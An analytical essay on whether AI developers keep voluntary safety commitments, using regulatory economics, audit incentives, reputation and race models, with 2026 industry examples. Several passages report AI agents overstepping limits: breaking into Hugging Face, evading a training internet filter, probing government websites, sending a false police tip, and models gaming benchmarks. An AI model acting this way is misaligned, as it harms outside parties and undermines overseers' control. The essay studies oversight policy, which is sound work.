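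If factories weight next year at 0.9 times this year, being in the ordinary group is worth 10 more than being in the watched group. A watched factory that cheats pays an expected fine of 4. One that complies spends 10 but gains an 80 per cent chance of release, which is worth 7.2 today, so its net cost is 2.8. It therefore complies, even though the fine itself is half the cost of compliance.

But ordinary factories still break the rules until an inspector catches them. In the long run, only a fifth of factories comply at any one time. For an air-pollution agency, that is much better than no factories complying, but it is much less reassuring if a single dangerous AI model could do great damage.

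Laboratory evidence only partly supports the idea. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had people move between two inspection groups like those in Harrington's model. Participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which the experimenters attributed to limited rationality. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a different explanation of the EPA's record, in which the agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. An AI regulator might overlook a late report from a developer that gives its testers generous access.

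There is stronger evidence that escalation matters in practice. The EPA imposes higher fines on repeat air polluters and can designate a plant a high-priority violator. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, used data on this system to estimate a model of when plants invest in pollution controls. They estimated that without escalation, pollution damages would rise by 164 per cent if fines stayed the same, and fines would have to rise by 519 per cent to keep damages constant. These are model predictions, since the EPA never switched escalation off, and they concern an agency with legal powers to inspect and fine.

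The same approach would help with false alarms in the AI bargain. Suppose that after an alarm a developer must keep its promise for two releases without support, and that a breach during this probation restarts it. With q at 0.5 and f at 0.05 for ordinary releases, this would deter cheating if the regulator catches about nine in ten breaches during probation. An honest developer would spend about one release in eleven on probation, compared with a third under suspension, and the public would keep the safety measures throughout. The regulator would need only enough inspectors to examine a few releases thoroughly, but it would also need access to the company.

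### Who may audit, and who pays?

The Accord's external auditors could provide that access, but the document sets no qualifications for them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also doesn't define independence and has no procedure for handling conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that had helped design its controls. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the document does have the gaps she describes.

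The September pledges to accept *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company, go further than the Accord. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who watch models in training, speak directly to employees and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. The bargain depends on this verification, but Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

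Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture and is paying for its work directly, although it says the funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. On the day the companies announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for independent evaluators who have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture hardly meets the first condition, since it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide.

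METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would fund its own part in Anthropic's scheme. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### What OpenAI's assessors may see

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and presented the work as part of its commitments under the Accord. Much of the detail below comes from the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

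| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | A single run; no final agreement on a wider check of monitoring |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
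| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Employees have much freer access than the assessors do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

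Limited time also constrains investigators. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. They had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that. Readers would probably be suspicious of a refusal, so OpenAI has some reason to cooperate.

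A more basic problem is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. Apollo may discover that a model is deceptive, which would be valuable but wouldn't show whether OpenAI had cut short a test it had promised. The assessments may therefore make models safer without raising q much.

Employees could fill some of that gap, but OpenAI recently fired three safety staff who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, other employees will probably now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

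A developer that expected bad news would find it harder to cancel an audit if the law required it. An Illinois law, SB 315, already provides for safety audits. But even a compulsory audit leaves a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, because an auditor that finds too many problems may lose the client.

### Paying auditors to look hard

A government could pay the auditors instead, but *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows that an obvious way of doing so would backfire. In the paper's model, AI companies must hire a government-licensed private auditor. A careful auditor has a good chance of detecting unsafe work but loses 1 per company before any government payment. A careless auditor breaks even and detects nothing. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how safely to work.

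Suppose the government pays auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. If careful auditing scares companies into working safely, the auditors earn no bounties and lose money. They then become careless, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors for every audit unless the government finds that they missed unsafe work they should have detected, so that careful auditors earn a steady income even when their clients are safe.

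The government still has to discover what the auditors missed. Suppose careful work costs an auditor 1 per company. If the government pays 2 per company and discovers half of the failures, a careless auditor with unsafe clients earns 1 on average, the same as a careful one, so the payment has to be more than 2 to make care worthwhile. If the government discovers only a tenth of the failures, it has to pay more than 10. Bova and colleagues warn that overly generous payments can lead auditors to slow down companies whose work carries little risk. So a government that wants to rely on private auditors still needs capable inspectors of its own.

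## Can a developer's reputation do what the government's threat does not?

A developer that breaks a safety promise may lose government support, but its customers may also buy from a rival, its researchers may resign and its investors may sell their shares.

These losses add to whatever the government threatens, so reputation can help deter a breach even where it is too weak to do so alone. In the running example, a regulator that catches only a fifth of breaches can't deter cheating, because even permanent withdrawal costs the developer an expected 9 and a breach saves it 10. If each breach the regulator catches also becomes public and costs the developer 10 in lost trade, the expected loss rises to 11, and the developer keeps its commitment.

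### Why an opportunist may keep its word

If everyone knows which release will be the last, the basic bargain fails at that release, and therefore at every earlier one. In 1982, Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* and Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* showed that a little doubt about a player's motives can prevent this. Both papers consider an established firm that faces a series of possible competitors. A price war against any one of them costs the firm more than sharing the market, so a threat to fight looks empty. But if competitors think there is a small chance that the firm will always fight, whatever the cost, even an ordinary firm will fight the early ones, because giving way once would show the rest that it does not always fight.

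The same reasoning applies to promises. Suppose outsiders think there is a 1 per cent chance that a developer is committed, meaning that it would keep its safety promise however much it lost by doing so. Otherwise it is an opportunist. At each release, outsiders deal with the developer only if they think it is at least 50 per cent likely to keep its word. The developer gains 15 per release from their trust and loses 10 each time it keeps its word, and everyone knows there will be 20 releases.

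At the last release an opportunist will cheat, so outsiders need to be at least 50 per cent sure that the developer is committed. With two releases left they need to be only 25 per cent sure, because an opportunist now has some reason to behave. The requirement halves with each extra release, and with seven left it is below 1 per cent. The opportunist therefore keeps its word at the first 13 releases and then starts to risk cheating. If the chance that the developer is committed were a tenth as large, an opportunist would still keep its word for the first ten.

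Outsiders learn nothing about the developer's motives from those 13 releases, since a committed developer and an opportunist do the same thing.

Reputation can also rule out the bad equilibria of a repeated game, in which nobody trusts anybody. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) shows that if there is some chance that a player is committed, and the player is patient enough, it can earn almost as much in any equilibrium as if it could publicly commit itself.

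Suppose outsiders at first distrust the developer, but it keeps its word. Each time it does so when they thought it would probably cheat, their estimate of the chance that it is committed more than doubles. If they start at 1 per cent, their estimate is above 64 per cent after six such times, and they have to trust it from then on.

The developer has to pay for those six releases before it gets anything in return. If it gives each release 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the six releases cost it about 47 in present value, and the trust it earns afterwards is worth only about 27. At a weight of 0.96, the earlier estimate for OpenAI's pace, the cost is about 54 and the later trust is worth about 98. Building a reputation from nothing takes more patience than keeping one. Fudenberg and Levine also assumed an audience that cares only about the current round, which describes customers better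 than a government that has its own reputation to protect.

### Why reputations fade

The analysis so far assumes that outsiders can see whether the developer keeps its word. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied what happens when outsiders see only unreliable signs of this. They found that an opportunist can't keep up a false reputation forever. Once outsiders are almost certain that the developer is committed, they attribute bad news to chance, so an opportunist can cheat with little immediate harm to its reputation. But if it cheats often enough, the bad news accumulates and outsiders eventually learn that it is an opportunist.

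This can take a long time. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that outsiders find a serious flaw in 20 per cent of properly tested models and 50 per cent of badly tested ones, and that they are 95 per cent sure a developer always runs its tests. If the developer skips its tests and they find a flaw, they should still be 88 per cent sure, so its reputation suffers little. If it went on skipping tests, their confidence would typically take about 13 releases to fall to 50 per cent, or two and a half years at OpenAI's pace.

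Cripps and his co-authors concluded that a reputation lasts only if something renews doubt about what the player is like. A new chief executive or head of safety might do so, because outsiders would have to start judging the developer again.

Developers may also share a reputation. Tirole (1996) modelled a group in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* whose members' individual records are hard to see, so outsiders judge each member partly by the group's past conduct. Newcomers suffer for their predecessors' misconduct. Because good behaviour earns them little credit, they have less reason to behave well, and the group's bad reputation can outlast the members who caused it.

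Shared blame weakens a voluntary commitment. Suppose a breach saves a company 10 but causes a loss of trust worth 45. If the public blames only that company, it has a strong reason not to cheat. If the public blames all six signatories of the Accord equally, that company loses only 7.5, less than it saves.

### Who is watching?

Customers could take away the most money, but they mainly care about harm to themselves. A hospital might drop a developer whose model leaks patient records. It has much less reason to find out whether the developer finished testing if the model could help someone make biological weapons, because the victims would be strangers.

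Customers recently gained more information about how AI models behave. On 1 December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of their results on 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to get a good score in 0.8 per cent of cases, compared with 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the content it processed. Results like these let customers avoid a model that behaves badly, but they don't show whether its developer kept a promise.

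Employees know more and are hard to replace. After staff protested against a military contract in 2018, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. But Wildeford recounts that Google later dismissed employees who protested against a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and in 2025 it dropped the pledge, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

It is less clear which way investors push, because they dislike scandals and lawsuits but also dislike a company that falls behind. Anthropic's shares have begun trading, so it now has to satisfy public shareholders too (Zvi, *AI #195*). KSL reported that when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development in September, some critics thought they were trying to please investors before their companies' listings and to prepare for midterm elections that might bring in less friendly politicians.

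Officials can reward a good reputation with the kinds of support described earlier. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, thinks developers already get this reward without earning it. "All that they're getting is grace from this government," she told the Associated Press. But developers may gain little from candour. When Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, the White House replied that telling the government was "not optional".

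### Can the press act as a regulator?

Reporters have sometimes changed what developers do. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI then removed the clauses. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) cite this case and ask whether press coverage could make AI products safe without government enforcement.

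In the model, developers choose whether to make a safe product, which costs more, and users choose whether to adopt it. Users gain from adopting a safe product and lose from adopting an unsafe one. They can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a free news source that is no more accurate than a coin toss, or pay for one that investigates and is usually right. Developers and users each gradually copy the most successful members of their own group.

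A developer gains from safety only if enough users follow the reliable source. With the paper's values, adoption adds 0.4 to a developer's payoff, safety subtracts 0.1, and the reliable source is right 90 per cent of the time, so at least 31 per cent of users must follow that source. If safety reduces the payoff by 0.2, at least 63 per cent must follow it. If the reduction is more than 0.32, the developer doesn't gain from safety even if every user follows the source.

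Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that press coverage could sustain safe development over a wide range of conditions. It failed when reporting was too inaccurate, or when either reporting or safety cost too much. The starting point mattered too. They tried more than a million starting mixtures of behaviour, and 38.6 per cent ended with every developer making unsafe products and no users adopting them. (Smaller simulations with some random experimentation could escape from that state.)

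Even when most products in the model became safe, they did not stay that way. Users stopped paying for reliable news and adopted every product, which made unsafe products profitable again. This is a reason to doubt that public attention will protect a commitment through many quiet releases. The model also covers only harm to users, so it leaves out many of the dangers that safety commitments are meant to address.

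### How well have developers kept their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check on the 2023 White House promises. The team turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models or runs a programme to detect insider threats, and scored the original fifteen companies and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

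The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3 per cent.

The companies did better where openness helped them commercially. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider-threat programme. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' parameters from theft. The paper gives the average for that commitment as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure is possible with eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7 per cent.

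This is roughly what one would expect if companies were acting to protect their reputations, which depend on what outsiders can see. But the scoring method could produce the same pattern. A company that protected its models carefully and kept quiet about it would get a zero, even though only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell how much the companies would have done without signing. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for the eight that joined in September. The researchers suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

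The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. By late 2025 it had twenty signatories, four more than at the summit, and eight of them had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria to compare the twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for the Canadian company Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

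These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding for a field as young as AI risk management. Yet a framework that combined the best existing practices of the twelve companies would score 54 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies hedged important steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider". A company that promised only to consider a pause can hardly damage its reputation by deciding against one.

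A broader assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), graded nine companies on 37 indicators in July, using evidence up to 3 June. The next table shows its grades alongside the other results.

| Company | White House commitments, score at end of 2024 | Framework promised at Seoul | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C |
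| Google | 77% | Published | C |
| Meta | 67% | Published | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Not published | D− |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not published | F |

The other two companies, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, hadn't signed at Seoul and got a D− and an F. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented the previous edition in December. Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a lower grade this time and only Meta got a higher one.

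The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds, in some cases by making a pause depend on what rivals do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", the kind of spillover Tirole's theory would predict. All four companies rewrote their pledges in advance instead of breaking them at a particular release, and a rewrite does less visible damage to a reputation than an outright breach.

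There is reason for some caution about the grades. Seven reviewers averaged their own judgements, without fixed weights, and had to assume that official company reports were true. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the approach penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

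Some evidence suggests that companies care about their grades. Axios reported that five of the nine answered the institute's survey, whereas early editions drew little interest. But answering a survey takes little effort, and OpenAI's grade fell even though it took part.

### Late and missing reports

Developers have sometimes released a model without the safety report that outsiders expected. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a document on the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch the launch had been experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report because, it told TechCrunch, the model wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. Before the card came out, xAI's safety adviser,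 Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

Google and OpenAI argued that the promise didn't cover the release in question. They could argue this because the White House text applied only to models more powerful than those already available. People who can't tell whether a company broke its word have little reason to punish it, and none of the three companies visibly lost customers over these reports.

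### The pauses of 2026

After the incidents of summer 2026, developers held back some of their most valuable work, though on this record one might have expected them to carry on as usual.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August |
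| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and several weeks of its riskier training |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved software tools |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both sets of measures followed break-ins by the companies' own models. Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got past an internet filter during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

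OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the most striking of the four cases because the model was nearly finished and the company found the problem itself.

The cost to OpenAI was real but bearable. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by early December. If the gap was about six weeks, and GPT-6.1 would have added 5 per cent to annual revenue of $70 billion, OpenAI lost roughly $400 million in sales. That is more than half a per cent of its annual revenue, but hundreds of times the largest fine for a single violation of California's safety law.

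### Why did they hold back?

Reputation explains the timing of the August and September pauses fairly well. By the time OpenAI announced the first one, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack and OpenAI had admitted that its agents were probably responsible. In September, OpenAI announced a pause within hours of disclosing that its agents had probed government sites. Reputation explains the shelving of GPT-6.1 less well, because no outsider had yet seen the model fail. Still, a company that cared only about its image might have shelved the model if it expected it to misbehave when customers used it.

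Fear of a new federal law seems less likely to have been decisive, since Trump rejected new guardrails in mid-September, two weeks before news of the shelved release. But some executives did use restraint as an argument against outside limits. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Firms in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model behave similarly, doing just enough to make a campaign for a law not worth the trouble. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive has published a five-part plan for AI legislation, according to Zvi's *AI #197*, though a company that already restrains itself could gain from a law that makes its rivals do the same.

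Developers also had reason to fear what officials could do without a new law. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had blocked two of Anthropic's models in June and that OpenAI had limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government might also have blocked a new OpenAI model that strayed outside its limits. If OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 for fear of that, the government's threat was working, even though nobody had written it into a commitment.

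Fear of liability would explain the details of the pauses better than it would explain the shelved release. If a model breaks into another company's computers, that company could sue, and OpenAI's September pause covered work with software tools, which is how models reach outside systems. By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, however, it could have limited its exposure by releasing the model with fewer tools. A commercial motive is also possible, since businesses don't want to buy an agent that ignores its instructions.

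Genuine concern can explain all four decisions, including the one about a model that outsiders hadn't seen. It is less consistent with the same companies' retreat from their pause pledges. In February, Anthropic weakened its written promise to pause, and in August it paused some of its riskier work. Its managers may have wanted to keep the choice in their own hands but taken the danger seriously when it came. If so, a developer's written commitments are a poor guide to its conduct, which may be more or less cautious than they suggest.

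The most plausible explanation is that the incidents both alarmed managers and made every outside penalty more likely. The evidence can't separate these motives because the incidents triggered them all together. Kreps and Wilson's theory makes the motives even harder to identify, because it suggests that an opportunist with many releases ahead of it would also have given up $400 million to protect future revenue of $70 billion a year.

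Restraint would be better evidence of real commitment if it required a far greater sacrifice, or if the developer never expected anyone to hear about it. Internal documents might also help. The Federal Trade Commission has demanded safety records from OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's lawsuit may reveal more of OpenAI's, so outsiders could eventually learn what OpenAI's managers feared when they decided to wait.

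## What do competition and rising stakes do to the bargain?

In the basic model, a developer that breaks its promise saves only the cost of the safety measure. Competition gives it another reason to cheat. If it cuts its tests short, it may launch before a rival and win customers who would otherwise have gone to that rival. Let G be the value of this gain. The developer can collect it only once, because the rival will stop waiting as soon as it sees what has happened. The condition for keeping the promise, βqV ≥ c, then becomes

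βqV ≥ c + G

In the running example, with b = 15, c = 10 and β = 0.9, the developer loses 45 in future support if it commits a breach that the regulator is certain to catch. It therefore keeps its promise as long as G is no more than 35. If the regulator catches only half of breaches, the limit is 12.5.

The limit of 35 is small next to a large developer's revenue. By the earlier estimate, a three-week delay costs a company with annual revenue of $65 billion about $190 million in sales. If c is $190 million and support is worth 1.5 times that, the limit on G is $665 million, or about 1 per cent of a year's revenue. A developer that expected to take more than that from its rivals by launching first would cheat, even if it was sure to be caught.

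A rival that routinely ignores safety does even more damage, because the developer then loses customers with each release where it keeps its promise. It sacrifices more by keeping the promise today and has less to gain from the bargain in future. In the example, the developer would break its promise if keeping it meant losing more than 3.5 per release, though it could resist a one-off gain of up to ten times that. Whether two developers both keep their promises or both cheat can therefore depend on what each expects the other to do.

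Competition also helps the regulator. It makes a developer easier to replace, and it gives rivals good reason to report a breach they suspect. The tip about Anthropic's Fable 5 reportedly came from Amazon, which makes its own models. If such tips raised the share of breaches the regulator detects from 50 to 80 per cent, the limit on G would rise from 12.5 to 26.

### When the prize doubles

So far G has stayed the same from one release to the next. Suppose instead that it starts at 5 and doubles with each release, because each model is more valuable than the last. It is then 10 at the second release, 20 at the third and 40 at the fourth, which is over the limit of 35. A developer that considered each release separately would keep its commitment for the first three releases and break it at the fourth.

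The problem is worse if both sides foresee it, because the bargain then fails from the first release, as it does when everyone knows which release will be the last. The developer expects no support for the fourth release, so it cheats at the third, where cheating is worth 30. The same reasoning applies to each earlier release, back to the first.

A regulator that kept providing support until it saw a breach wouldn't prevent this. If the developer expects its rival to cheat at the second release, it can cheat now and gain 15, or wait and get one more round of support, worth 13.5 today. It might hold back if it had no rival, because the prize will be bigger next time, but with a rival it can't be sure the prize will still be there.

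Cartels have a similar problem. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, considered firms that have agreed to keep prices high while demand fluctuates at random. A firm that undercuts the others gains most in a boom, when there are the most customers to take. Its punishment comes later, when demand will probably be closer to normal. Cooperation is therefore hardest when present gains are large relative to future ones. The cartel can still survive a boom by setting a lower price, which leaves less to gain from undercutting.

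A regulator could do something similar by asking for less testing at the releases where developers are most tempted to break their promise. Suppose that shorter tests reduce c and G in proportion. At the fourth release, keeping the full promise costs the developer 50 and the threat is worth 45, so the regulator could ask for at most 90 per cent of the tests. It could ask for only half at the fifth release and about a quarter at the sixth. This would preserve the bargain, but developers would test least when the stakes were highest.

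The regulator could instead offer more support. If the prize stopped growing at 40, permanently raising b from 15 to about 15.6 would be enough, because the developer would lose the increase at every later release if it broke its commitment. For a prize of 80, b would have to be 20, and for 160, about 29. Unlike a fixed defence contract, permission to sell models becomes more valuable as they improve.

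### What if nobody knows the last round?

The bargain unravels from the start only if everyone knows when the prize will become too large, and nobody knows that. Progress may slow, and a developer can't tell years in advance which model will be worth breaking a promise for.

Suppose that at each release there is some chance that the next one will be decisive, with a prize so large that the developer would break any promise to win it. The bargain ends when that release comes, and until then the prize at each release stays the same. The chance of a decisive release lowers β, just as a possible change of policy does. The next table shows how high that chance can be before the developer cheats straight away, assuming that the regulator catches every breach.

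| Prize at an ordinary release (G) | Highest tolerable chance that the next release is decisive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 35 | 0% |

With a prize of 5, the bargain holds if the developer expects the decisive release to be at least six releases away on average, or about 14 months at OpenAI's pace. With a prize of 20, that release has to be about four years away.

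Uncertainty therefore sustains the bargain while the prize is small and a decisive model seems remote, but it helps much less as the prize grows. A larger prize gives the developer more to gain from breaking its commitments now, and it also suggests that the decisive release may be close. If a developer's managers are convinced that they will build an overwhelmingly valuable model within a year, they will act as if they know which round is the last, even if they are wrong.

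### A race in which developers can choose to promise

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) argue in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that punishing only developers who break a promise can work better than punishing all unsafe development, whether or not the developer promised anything. A government might prefer the broader policy if competition makes promises so fragile.

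In the model, two developers race for a prize of 10,000, which they share if they tie. A safe developer pays 1 at each step and needs 100 steps on average to finish. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves 1.5 times as fast, but it may lose everything it has gained in a disaster. The developers also divide a small income of 4 at each step.

Suppose the risk of disaster is 50 per cent, and ignore the small income and costs. Two safe developers earn 50 each per step. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and would earn 75 each, but disaster strikes half the time, so they can expect only 37.5. An unsafe developer racing against a safe one takes the whole prize of 150 per step, and can expect 75 after allowing for disaster. Each developer is therefore tempted to be unsafe even though both would be better off if both were safe, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma.

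At other levels of risk there is no such conflict.

| Risk of disaster | Best for the two developers together | What developers tend to do without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

If s is the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development, the two boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe development were three times as fast, the dilemma would run from 67 to 89 per cent, so developers would take even greater risks to win.

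Government action is needed only in the middle range. A regulator that punishes every unsafe developer may also stop developers from taking risks in the low range, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. The regulator could avoid it by working out the risk in advance, but there is rarely enough data to do so early in a technology's life.

Their alternative is to let the two developers agree beforehand to work safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A developer that accepts and then cheats faces a sanction, but one that declines can take risks openly without punishment.

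One simulation modeled 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies do best. At low risk, most declined to commit and worked unsafely. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most common strategy was to sign, work safely with other signers, punish signers who cheated, and work unsafely against anyone who refused to sign. At high risk, most developers worked safely without signing anything. Agreements thus reduced unsafe development in much of the middle range without suppressing it at low risk.

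Sanctions in the model slow a cheat down, typically from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5. A partner that loses only 0.3 of its own speed of 1 by imposing the sanction still wins the race. If punishing brings the partner to a halt, some cheats survive. An outside institution avoids this problem because it isn't in the race, and its sanctions gave results similar to effective punishment by a partner. They worked less well in the middle range when the institution could slow a cheat only to 1, the speed of a safe developer.

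All this depends heavily on the agreement being binding. In the model, the partner or the institution sees every breach, and a cheat can't escape the sanction. Han and colleagues say that legal contracts could ensure compliance, but no such contract backs AI developers' promises to governments. If nobody punished cheats, a developer could sign and then race ahead while its partner worked safely, so signing would mean nothing.

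Withdrawing support could take the place of the contract, but a developer is slowed down only by losing certain kinds of support. Losing a defence contract doesn't delay its next model. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June came closer to slowing a developer down. If a developer released a model prematurely, a government could cancel most of G by holding the model back until the developer's rivals had finished their tests.

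The model's result that risk-taking is worthwhile when the risk of disaster is low deserves some scepticism. In the model, the unsafe developer loses its winnings in a disaster but no one else is harmed, so even a 30 per cent chance of disaster can be worth taking. If the public were harmed too, unsafe development would be the better choice only at much lower risks, and a developer's freedom to decline the agreement would look much less attractive.

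### Leaving the effort to others

A law would bind every developer, so each can hope that the others will do enough to prevent it. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied this *free-riding*, in which a firm benefits from others' efforts without contributing.

In the simplest example, two identical factories each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. Deeper cuts cost more per unit, so cutting 2 units costs a factory $4 and cutting 4 units costs $16. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16 units and will tax both factories at $4 a unit if they don't achieve this voluntarily. Each factory decides whether to join the effort, with these profits.

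| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | A earns $96; B earns $96 | A earns $84; B earns $100 |
| **A stays out** | A earns $100; B earns $84 | A earns $64; B earns $64 |

If B stays out, A does better by cutting all 4 units itself than by paying the tax. If B joins, A does better by staying out. So one factory makes all the cuts, but the model doesn't determine which one.

The same logic applies to larger industries. Only as many firms join as are needed to make joining worthwhile. Each member stays because, if it left, the effort would collapse and the government would impose the tax. If there were six of these factories, the same number as the Accord has signatories, two would cut 6 units each and four would do nothing. The industry would still meet its target, but the cuts would cost $72 instead of $24. There is also a bad equilibrium in which no firm joins because none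 expects the others to.

Some firms can free-ride because the tax costs firms much more than the clean-up does. If the threatened law only required each firm to make its share of the cuts, the industry could meet the target voluntarily only if every firm joined, and it would gain nothing from avoiding the law.

Unlike the factories in this example, which can make up for each other's pollution, AI developers can't make a rival's model safe by testing their own carefully. If legislators acted as soon as any developer broke its promise, no developer could free-ride, but any that expected a rival to break its promise would have less reason to keep its own. If legislators tolerated one or two laggards, each developer would want to be one of them.

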